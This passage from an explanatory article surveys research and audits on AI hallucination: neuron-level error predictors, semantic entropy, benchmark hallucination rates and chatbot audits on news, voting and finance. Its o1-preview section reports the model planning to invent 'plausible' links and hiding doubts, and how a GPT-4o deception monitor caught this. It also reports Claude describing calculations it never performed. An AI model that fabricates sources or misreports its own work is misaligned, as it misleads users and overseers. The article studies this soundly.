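That information does not always affect the answer. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given item, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. They also studied questions that a chat model had answered when it could have declined. One feature, which normally responds to phrases such as "remains under investigation", partly separated the wrong answers from the right ones. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, about the same as the simulated model that had to withhold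 half of its correct answers. A chatbot that relied on this feature to decide when to abstain would probably have to withhold a similar share of its correct answers.

### Neurons that predict errors

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for a signal in individual neurons, the basic computing units of a network. They asked each model trivia questions ten times over. They kept 1,000 questions that it got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining. For each neuron $j$, they measured how much it contributed to its layer's output at each token $t$ of the answer:

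$$\mathrm{CETT}_{j,t}=\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)}\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert} .$$

The numerator is the size of neuron $j$'s contribution to the layer's output, and the denominator is the size of the whole output. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from these ratios whether an answer was false. They added a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, so that it relied on very few neurons. The neurons whose activity counted towards "false" are called H-Neurons (H for hallucination), and they make up less than 0.1% of all neurons.

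Across six open models, the classifiers correctly judged 70% to 84% of new trivia answers and 66% to 76% of answers to biomedical questions. On questions about things that don't exist, such as who makes a medicine called "volor pri octacap", accuracy ranged from 43% for Llama-3.1-8B to 97% for Llama-3.3-70B. Randomly chosen neurons did better than H-Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, at 51%. In Mistral-7B they reached 81%, compared with 91% for H-Neurons, so much of the signal evidently lies outside the H-Neurons.

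Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying the neurons' activity by factors from zero to three. As the activity rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises (one question asked about cats' feathers), trust misleading text, give up correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and obey harmful instructions. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode *over-compliance*, a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, the same tendency leads a model to invent an answer and to give in to a mistaken user.

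These tests measured compliance, not how often the models invented facts, so they don't show that over-compliance causes fabrication. The idea is attractive because it would explain why a chatbot can hold firm when it doesn't know a fact but give in when it does. The trend in the tests was also uneven, since agreement with doubtful users rose at first and then fell in the smallest model. The researchers suggest that such strong amplification can push a model outside its normal range, which makes the results harder to interpret.

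The classifiers also worked on the base versions of all six models, and post-training changed the H-Neurons less than it changed most other neurons. This fits the Gemma results and suggests that ordinary post-training leaves the underlying mechanism largely unchanged.

Two studies from 2026 confirm that such neurons predict errors but cast doubt on how general and how special they are. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) repeated the procedure in six domains with five small models. On the same scale, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, classifiers scored 0.78 on average in the domain they were trained on and 0.56 in the others. Some results were reversed. In one model, a classifier trained on computer code scored 0.21 on moral questions, so activity that went with errors about code tended to go with correct answers about morals.

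But the six domains involved different tasks as well as different subjects. One task was to label the sentiment of financial news, and another was to spot vulnerable code. A wrong label is hardly an invented fact. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu et al., 2026) compared three sets of factual questions and found better transfer between them. A classifier trained on trivia scored 0.87 on biomedical questions, although one trained on biomedical questions scored only 0.63 on trivia. The two studies are compatible if factual questions share part of a signal that fades as the task changes.

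Cavus and colleagues also checked whether the procedure finds the same neurons each time, and found that it mostly doesn't. In a Gemma model, 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked other neurons that the procedure had left out. The penalty that keeps the list short picks one member of such a cluster more or less arbitrarily. When the researchers resampled the training data, the resulting lists overlapped only moderately. A short list of neurons that predict hallucination therefore doesn't prove that hallucination happens in those neurons.

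Nor is there much sign that switching them off would help. Vaddi and Vaddi did so in three models, and the error rate changed by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. In the experiment by Cavus and colleagues, switching the neurons off lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Interfering with random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so less than half of the drop seems specific to the H-Neurons. Even the direction is hard to interpret, because the scoring counted refusals as wrong. A model that had become more willing to abstain would have lost points too. For now, H-Neurons are useful for flagging likely errors but unproven as a way to prevent them. (A related tool, the belief probe, estimates whether a model treats a statement as true, and researchers have used it to study retraction.)

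### Asking the same question again

Users of a commercial chatbot, who cannot inspect its neurons, can look for signs of fabrication by repeating a question. When the model lacks the fact, its answers tend to differ.

*Semantic entropy* turns this into a number. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied it to confabulation in a *Nature* paper in 2024. The software asks the same question several times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. It then computes

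$$H=-\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of answers in group $c$. If all the answers agree, $H$ is zero. The DeepSeek model that gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts would score $\log 3$, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three answers.

The measure can miss fabrications and flag correct answers. A chatbot that recommends the same non-existent software package every time gets a low score, while a request with many good answers, such as "name a novel by Dickens", can get a high score without any error. The extra attempts also take time and money. Later researchers reduced both by training probes to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity in a single pass. The probes performed about as well as repeated sampling, according to Vaddi and Vaddi, so a model's activity on one attempt indicates whether its other attempts would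 disagree.

Inconsistent answers show that a model has no settled answer. But they can arise by chance, like different rolls of a die, so they don't show that the model has an internal signal of this that could make it stop.

### The brownie recipes

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer offer another kind of evidence. OpenAI's safety report for o1-preview, one of the first such models, released in September 2024, includes a conversation about brownie recipes in which the user asked for more references (OpenAI, 2024). In its reasoning, the model wrote that it should give "actual or plausible links" and that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones." Its answer listed twelve recipes with descriptions and links, none of which existed, according to OpenAI. The answer did not mention that the model could not look anything up.

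OpenAI had found the case by having another model, GPT-4o, search o1-preview's reasoning and answers for signs of deception. This monitor flagged 811 of about 102,000 responses to synthetic prompts, or 0.8%. OpenAI classed 389 of these as "intentional hallucinations", meaning that the reasoning contained some evidence that the model knew the answer was incorrect. It classed another 183 as unintentional. Most of the intentional ones came from requests for articles, websites, books or similar sources that the model could not check.

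In another 18 cases, the reasoning contained doubts that were missing from the answer. One user asked for a word that fitted six clues about a game. The reasoning arrived at "Magic", followed by a note that this might be wrong and two alternatives, "Battle" and "Hope". The answer gave "Magic" as the word that fitted every clue.

These numbers are rough. The monitor was 92% accurate on a small set of test examples, but it flagged so few responses that a false-alarm rate of only 0.4% on ordinary responses would account for half the flags. It could also miss deception that left no trace in the written reasoning. And because it was meant to flag deception, not most ordinary mistakes, the figures do not mean that two-thirds of all fabrications are deliberate.

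OpenAI (2024) reported in December that intentional hallucinations had fallen from 0.38% of responses to 0.04% with the full version of o1. In one example, a user asked for papers about X-ray imaging. The model's reasoning suggested that it could not find references, but it then supplied four. OpenAI searched for the first, a supposed 2018 article in the *Journal of Synchrotron Radiation*, and could not find it.

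### Honest error, bullshit or lying?

People describe a chatbot's fabrications as honest mistakes, bullshit or lies. These descriptions imply different states of mind. Someone who makes an honest mistake believes what they say. A liar believes that what they say is false and wants to mislead the listener. A bullshitter, in Harry Frankfurt's sense, doesn't care whether their claims are true.

The Karpathy answer is the best evidence that a fabrication can be an honest error. The features that normally indicate a known answer were active, so the model's internal signal of what it knew was, in effect, wrong. False statements rewarded by reinforcement learning also seem to be honest errors. Atmakuru and Goyal found that models give such statements a higher probability after training, which is about as close to a false belief as a language model is likely to come. The miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK"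 are another plausible example.

The word "honest" fits poorly because the answer was stated without any doubt, and a person who half remembers a title will usually say so. Karpathy's name was some reason to expect the model to have information about him, but no reason to choose that particular paper. When there is a signal of uncertainty inside the model, a flat assertion hides it from the user, even if nothing in the model was aimed at hiding it.

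Bullshit fits these flat guesses better. The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT's output in general is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense. DeVilling takes a similar view and explains how a machine could produce bullshit without having any intentions. On this account, a statement is bullshit if its force depends on the impression it will make and not on the evidence for it. Training on human ratings rewards answers for the impression they make, so it can lead a model to produce bullshit.

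Anthropic uses Frankfurt's word, "bullshit", for cases in which Claude claimed to have calculated the cosine of a large number but researchers found no evidence of any calculation. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that led to it. Not every false account of this kind is bullshit, though. When Claude adds 36 and 59, it combines a rough estimate with a separate computation of the last digit, but if a user asks how it got the answer, it describes the standard method of carrying the one. The sum is right, and the model may have no access to the method it used.

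"Bullshit" is too strong a description of chatbots in general. A system wholly indifferent to truth would not hold back answers about unfamiliar people by default. Training also gives models some incentive towards truth, because raters notice some errors and developers directly reward correct final answers, though DeVilling argues that training on ratings gives them none. The definition is also too broad to explain fabrication, because the same process produces true statements such as "The capital of France is Paris". The term fits particular answers better, just as a generally truthful person can bluff about a book they haven't read.

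The case for lying rests mainly on the brownie links. Tangermann's article for the news site Futurism, *OpenAI's Strawberry "Thought Process" Sometimes Shows It Scheming to Trick Users*, describes them in those terms. The model's reasoning included a limitation and a plan to get around it, and its answer concealed both. Most people would call it lying if a human assistant did the same.

There are two serious doubts about this reading. First, a commenter on the forum post *Why is o1 so deceptive?* pointed out that language models can recall many web addresses from training without looking them up. The first link was to Sally's Baking Addiction, a real site with many brownie recipes, and GPT-4o treated the address as genuine when the commenter asked about it. So "plausible" may have meant a best guess at a real page. Second, written reasoning may not reflect what a model computes. OpenAI itself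 calls this an open research question.

The first doubt weakens the charge that the model knew the links were false, but it doesn't excuse the failure to say that they were guesses, which is what the user most needed to know. The motive seems to have been to satisfy the request, since OpenAI's monitor found no case in which o1-preview deceived a user for any other reason. This could still be lying, because people also lie to please, but it suggests that the model was closer to bluffing than to pursuing a plan of its own.

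Different fabrications therefore deserve different descriptions. Fabrications triggered by familiar names and false statements learned in training are closest to honest error. Guesses that change with every attempt, such as Kalai's birthdays and the expansions of "PGGB", are closest to bullshit, because the model had no settled answer and still gave an exact one. False claims of having done something, such as the imaginary calculation or the actions that OpenAI's later model o3 invented, are also closest to bullshit, unless the reasoning shows that the model registered the truth. Lying is a reasonable word only where there is such evidence, as there may be with the brownie links. Users could not easily see that evidence, because ChatGPT showed them a summary of o1-preview's reasoning instead of the full text.

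## How often do models fabricate in controlled tests?

Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on the test. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 models fell to about 1% on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On HalluHard, a test released in February 2026, models from the same family had rates between 65% and 85%. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures. HalluHard's questions are more obscure, and its definition of a hallucination is strict. The choice of denominator can affect the rate just as much as the choice of test.

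These tests also count errors wherever they came from, so a hallucination rate includes some repeated misinformation as well as fabrication.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

AA-Omniscience tests what models can recall without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 and released version 1.1 in October 2026. The current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. A model answers each question once, in its own words. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, compares the reply with the known answer and marks it correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

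Let $R$ be the percentage of questions that a model gets right and $W$ the percentage it gets wrong. The two main measures are

$$\text{net score}=R-W,\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{W}{100-R}.$$

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. Abstaining carries no penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the penalty for wrong answers in *AA-Omniscience* because most tests reward guessing, a complaint Kalai and colleagues also make. The penalty is fairly mild, though. A guess with probability $q$ of being right earns $q-(1-q)=2q-1$ points on average, so answering raises the expected score whenever $q$ is above one half. This includes answers with a 51% chance of being right, which will be wrong nearly half the time.

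The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Those questions also include the ones on which it abstained or gave a partial answer.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its top setting, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it did not get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Many users would care more about the share of its actual answers that were wrong. Ignoring partial answers, that is 12 out of 91, or about 13%.

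Fable 5.2 gets 12% of these questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of 57%. The two figures measure different things, so comparing one model's share of wrong answers with another model's hallucination rate is meaningless.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, which means it gives a wrong answer to only one of every 25 questions it fails to get right. But it must also give fewer correct answers than the top three versions of Fable 5.2, either because it has less knowledge or because it declines to answer more often. Those versions have the three best net scores, the lowest of which is 64, and Gemini would have ranked among them with any accuracy above about 66%.

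### Why the most accurate model rarely abstains

Guessing raises accuracy at the cost of extra wrong answers, and Fable 5.2 leaves only about 9% of the questions without a full answer.

Its predecessors show the trade-off more exactly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions in the older version of the test. Its accuracy was 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate was 72.6%, up from 63.6%. Those rates mean that Fable 5.1 got 23.8% of all questions wrong and Fable 5 got 22.0% wrong. Right and wrong answers both rose by 1.8 points, so the net score did not change. Fable 5.1 would get this result if it had the same knowledge as Fable 5 but answered a few more questions on which it had an even chance of being right, though the two may also have differed in other ways.

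The scores also reflect a product that may use more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in June that 9% of Fable 5's questions had gone to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8. The results for Fable 5.2 are labelled "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement.

Whether Fable or Gemini is the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Accuracy matters more to someone who mainly wants leads and checks every answer, while the share of answers that are wrong matters more to someone who acts on them without checking. If Gemini's accuracy were 60%, it would get 60 out of 100 questions right and one or two wrong, compared with 79 right and 12 wrong for Fable. Fable's 19 extra right answers would then come with about 10 extra wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good, but not if it does twice as much harm.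 Fable is clearly the better choice for a pub quiz, but clearly not for looking up the dose of a drug.

The hallucination rate matters most to people who ask about things the model is unlikely to know, such as the records of a small parish. The rate alone is a poor basis for choosing a model, because a model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate in the ranking at 8%. In an earlier ranking from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B came first with 1%. These models probably know few of the answers and decline nearly everything. The rate also covers different questions for each model, and the 21% that Fable 5.2 missed are presumably harder than the larger set that a weaker model missed.

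Developers publish their models' hallucination rates, but outsiders often can't tell what went into them. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its blog post gave the model's rate as 4.2% in the early afternoon and 2% by 5:20 p.m. The same edit lowered the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) found the changes in archived copies of the page. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would represent its best estimate of how the available model performs. That may well be right, but a rate that can halve in an afternoon under the same name is not much use for comparing different companies' models.

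### Fewer errors, but not always less guessing

Scores have improved quickly. SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions on which o4-mini outscored GPT-5-mini by guessing, is now nearly useless for testing models that can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and search got 95.1% right, and an estimated 3% of the test's own answers are wrong, so scores can hardly go any higher.

AA-Omniscience started out much harder. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one in the first results. The leader, Claude Opus 4.1, had a net score only slightly above zero and a hallucination rate of 48%, which together imply that it got roughly a third of the questions right and a third wrong, and left the rest unanswered. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, which predates Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the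 best net score, at 33. By the autumn of 2026, the best was 44, for GPT-6 Astra.

Fable 5.2's score of 67 comes from version 1.1 of the test, so it is not directly comparable with scores from the earlier version. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, replaced some others and corrected faulty ones, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Most models score lower on the new version, so the rise from 44 to 67 probably understates the improvement.

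Anthropic's and Google's models have improved in different ways. Between Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.2, the share of questions that Anthropic's best model got wrong fell from about a third to about an eighth, but its hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 57%. The newer model answers far more questions correctly, but when it lacks the answer, it guesses at least as readily as the older one did. The hallucination rate of Google's models has fallen. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was more than three times that of Claude Haiku 4.5, which puts it at roughly 80% or more. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4%. Greater knowledge alone can hardly explain a drop that large, so Google has presumably trained its newer models to abstain. If so, frequent guessing is partly a choice that developers can reverse.

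### Longer conversations, with sources

HalluHard imitates conversations in which someone asks for an explanation and then asks about that explanation. People often ask questions this way, though short questions with one right answer are easier to mark. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One legal question describes a mechanic on trial for assault and asks whether a witness may repeat something the mechanic said the night before. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations, and half from papers with between 5 and 30.

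After each reply, another language model writes a natural follow-up question, so every conversation has three turns. Outside coding, the model is instructed to cite a source for each factual claim. An automated judge picks out individual claims, looks for the cited source and reads it in full where possible, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited (*reference grounding*) and whether it supports the claim (*content grounding*). A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the three citation domains and checked up to five claims per reply.

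In coding, where package names and functions rarely come with citations, the judge instead checks the whole reply for software packages that don't exist, imports that would fail and calls to invented functions. A reply with even one such error counts as a hallucination.

Fan and colleagues tested two models both with and without web search. These are their hallucination rates, in per cent:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
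|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search cut Opus 4.5's average rate from 60% to about 30%. It helped greatly in research and medicine, but with search Opus did slightly worse on coding and GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law. The average also combines two different measures, the share of false claims in three domains and the share of faulty replies in the fourth.

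Search is much better at preventing invented sources than invented contents. On research questions, it reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%. With search, 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were still not supported by the source cited. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results, so they may have found the right paper and then made up what it said. Fan and colleagues give an example that a reader would miss by checking only that the cited paper exists. A model cited the real paper on SimpleQA but claimed that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

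Opus 4.5's 60% hallucination rate can include true statements with faulty citations, so it does not measure how much of what the model wrote was false. The judge's instructions for legal claims, which are similar to those for research and medicine, tell it to fail any claim that the source supports only in part, and to fail a citation if any detail, such as the year, is wrong. This standard is reasonable for a legal brief, where citations are part of the argument, but it is much stricter than the one most people apply to a chatbot.

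The judge is also a language model, GPT-5-mini, and it makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten replies. The judge agreed with their consensus on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of contents, while the students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%. The judge's disagreement on about one content verdict in eight matters little for the gap between 60% and 30%, but more for the six-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 without search. The check covered only research questions.

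AA-Omniscience is easier to grade, because the grader only compares a short answer with a known one. But a single grader from OpenAI marks all the models, including OpenAI's own. For another of its tests, Artificial Analysis uses models from three companies as graders to reduce bias towards models from their own family.

### Errors that carry over

Hallucination rates on HalluHard rose in later turns of conversations about law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, they found that GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of its 166 faulty first-turn references (about 20%), while Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

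This shows that errors carry over, but repeated references can't fully explain the rise, because at least 80% of the faulty ones never reappear. Some of the rise may come from the questions, since the prompt for the legal follow-ups calls for something specific that builds on the discussion, and specific questions are harder to answer from memory. A fair test would give a model the same follow-up question twice, once with its errors left in the conversation and once with them corrected.

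In coding conversations, fabrication rates fell from turn to turn. These conversations tend to start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to fabricate.

Reasoning before answering helped some models. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's fabrication rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with a little, rose to 33.5% at the medium setting, and fell to 25.7% at the highest. Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. One reason may be that longer reasoning leads to longer replies with more references, each of which could be wrong.

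A topic's obscurity seems to affect fabrication more than its subject area does. GPT-5 without reasoning made errors in 29% of its replies about Python and 62% of those about Elixir, a far less widely used programming language. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, models abstained more often when the artwork or paper in the question was made up than when it was real but little known. This fits the evidence from models' internals that a partly familiar name can suppress the default refusal. Tests built on imaginary people and places are convenient because every specific answer is wrong, but they can make a model look safer than it is because models abstain more readily on made-up items.

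All the models in these experiments date from 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better. GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5, and its average rate without reasoning was 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5.

### From hard questions to ordinary ones

Test designers choose questions that models get wrong, because a test that every model passes can't rank them. Error rates on these tests therefore depend on which questions the designers keep. If Artificial Analysis added 3,000 easy questions and Fable 5.2 got them all right, the model's share of wrong answers would fall from 12% to 6%. Its hallucination rate would stay at 57%, because the new questions wouldn't count toward it.

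That makes the hallucination rate more useful for thinking about ordinary use. If a model can correctly answer 98% of a person's questions, about 1.1% of its replies would be wrong at Fable 5.2's hallucination rate, and about 0.08% at Gemini 4 Carbon's. This calculation assumes that a model guesses as readily on everyday questions as on hard ones, which nobody has shown. It also ignores web search, which many chatbots now use, and the possibility that a person's questions contain mistakes or suggest an answer.

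Neither test provides much evidence about false claims concerning private individuals. OpenAI's PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, is a little more relevant. Audits of chatbot products are better evidence about everyday use because they include the search tools and settings that people use.

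## How often do people meet false answers in everyday use, and do they notice?

Auditors write questions that ordinary people might ask, put them to several chatbots, and check the answers. In audits from 2025 and 2026, the headline share of bad answers ranges from 14% for voting rules to 57% for personal finance. Much of that range comes from auditors defining a bad answer differently. In audits that sorted the faults by kind, outright inventions are a small minority, far less common than omissions and missing citations.

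### News, voting and money

In 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, most of them European, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about current affairs in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged the answers, and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) published the results in October as *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or wrong attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

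The 45% figure is therefore a weaker measure of false answers than it seems. A chatbot could lose marks for failing to credit a broadcaster, and the broadcasters had an obvious interest in getting credit. The 20% figure is a better measure, but it counts outdated details along with invented ones.

In a smaller BBC study in December 2024, 45 of the broadcaster's journalists assessed answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In their international report, the EBU and BBC note some improvement since then, but warn against comparing the two sets of results directly.

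Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* (2026) counts only errors that someone can verify, such as wrong dates, numbers and attributions, and reports at least one in about 30% of answers. Automated judges, which the company had tuned to match its human experts, marked the errors. The rate was 9% for ChatGPT, 25% for Gemini, 41% for Claude and 43% for Grok. Gemini had done worst in the broadcasters' study, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, but mostly because of poor sourcing. A ranking of chatbots can change completely when judges stop counting citations. Length also matters, because a single wrong date is enough to fail a long answer, so a chatbot that writes more has more chances to fail.

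The narrower voting audit, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good before the US midterm elections of November 2026, tested seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. The researchers copied questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact, according to the nonprofit's founder (Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*), and 5.9% contained errors that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

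Error rates varied widely between chatbots. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If all seven products gave equal numbers of answers, the other four must have had an average error rate of about 7%. The chatbots also refused to answer, failed or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

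Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, the interface that programmers use, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's reporting on both positions. The objection is reasonable in principle, since settings and search tools can change error rates greatly. But the nonprofit's comparison was internal, so its reply is hard for outsiders to assess. Forum AI also found Claude much less accurate than ChatGPT, which is some reason to think the gap is real, unless that test has the same weakness.

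The British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff annotated the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers, and scored them for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The resulting report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026, describes the results as mixed. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind some of the more sensitive civic questions. However, models repeatedly presented outdated policies as current and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

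Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but repeating them daily is valuable because it can separate a chatbot that is always right from one that happened to be right that day, which is impossible when each question is asked only once.

Saturn, a British company that supplies AI technology to financial advice firms, put 121 questions on subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax to 18 models, five times each. Randall (2026) reported in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that the 17 models still in service failed 57% of the time. A reply passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, so an otherwise perfect answer about pensions would fail if it left out one deadline.

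That is a sensible standard for professional advice, but a firm that serves professional advisers has a commercial reason to choose it. Even so, the models did poorly, passing only 54% of the time on the easiest questions, which needed no calculation, and 12% on the hardest. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, passed 61% of the time.

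### Sorting the errors

In Saturn's study, fabricated rules made up 6.1% of the failures and out-of-date guidance 2.3%, or about 3.5% and 1.3% of all answers. Various kinds of incomplete answers made up 55.5% of the failures, or nearly a third of all answers. Wrong calculations and other mistakes presumably account for much of the rest.

The fabrication rate in this audit was about one answer in 29, which is far below the headline figure but still high for a subject in which people act on the answers. Someone who asked thirty questions like Saturn's should expect about one invented rule, stated in the same tone as everything else.

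The British consumer group Which? found several kinds of error when it tested AI tools on money questions. ChatGPT invented a savings product. Copilot and Google's AI summaries quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024. ChatGPT also sent people looking for a lost pension to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A reader who checks an old web page may find apparent confirmation of the tax rates and the pensions service, because both were once real. The savings product should be easier to expose, because no bank offers it.

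Measuring how often chatbots repeat misinformation requires a different kind of audit, one that starts with claims already known to be false. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, has run such audits regularly since 2024. It found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news topics 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier (NewsGuard, 2025).

Part of that increase came from chatbots no longer declining to answer. *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) reported that they declined 31% of the questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025. In 2024, they therefore repeated the falsehood in 18 of every 69 answers they gave, or 26%. Counting only the questions they answered, the rate rose from 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals explains roughly half of the increase. NewsGuard also points out that the chatbots had gained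 live access to the web, where false claims about current events tend to appear before the corrections do.

The rate had fallen from 35% to just over 28% by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). That audit tested 11 chatbots on only ten false claims, so the fall could easily come from the choice of claims, which matters a great deal. When NewsGuard tested seven Chinese chatbots on ten false claims that favoured China, the chatbots failed to debunk them 53% of the time, as Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reported.

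In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested six chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. Unlike most audits, the test compared two ways of asking about each story. The testers asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and they also asked a question that assumed it had. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, they asked why Ukraine had bombed it. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). An answer counted as a debunking only if it was right at the start, analysed the claim accurately and reached the correct conclusion.

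NPR then looked at ordinary search results for the same questions. A search failed if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often than the search engines. For this kind of falsehood, a person who switches from a search engine to a chatbot is probably better informed. The AI summaries are more worrying because people see them without choosing to ask a chatbot.

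In August 2026, Full Fact (2026) reported 39 major chatbot errors over five months. Its journalists worked from false claims that were spreading in Britain, and most of the errors were cases of a chatbot repeating misinformation. Grok said that an AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest was real, and kept saying so after Full Fact had published a fact check. Two Gemini models did the same with a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission.

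Some of the 39 errors look like fabrications, however. One video showed a Gujarati community event in Blackburn, and Grok accepted a false claim that it was a UK city council meeting. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified it as the Handforth Parish Council meeting of December 2020, a video call that had gone viral years before. Gemini 3.1 Pro said that footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated, when the footage was real and only its caption was false. When Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, it was probably relying on outdated information. A count of misinformation errors can therefore include accepted false claims, fabrications and outdated facts, and the only way to tell them apart is to read the individual answers.

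OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's use of an API, much as Anthropic had objected to the voting study. The 39 errors are also a list of failures, so they don't show how often chatbots fail. They don't conflict with the better results in Full Fact's autumn report, which covered established civic topics. Those topics have had years of reliable coverage, while a fake video may have had none when a chatbot was asked about it. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

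### Invented citations in court and in research

Fabricated citations are easier to count in court than almost anywhere else because opposing lawyers have a reason to check them. The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, now keeps a public database of such cases.

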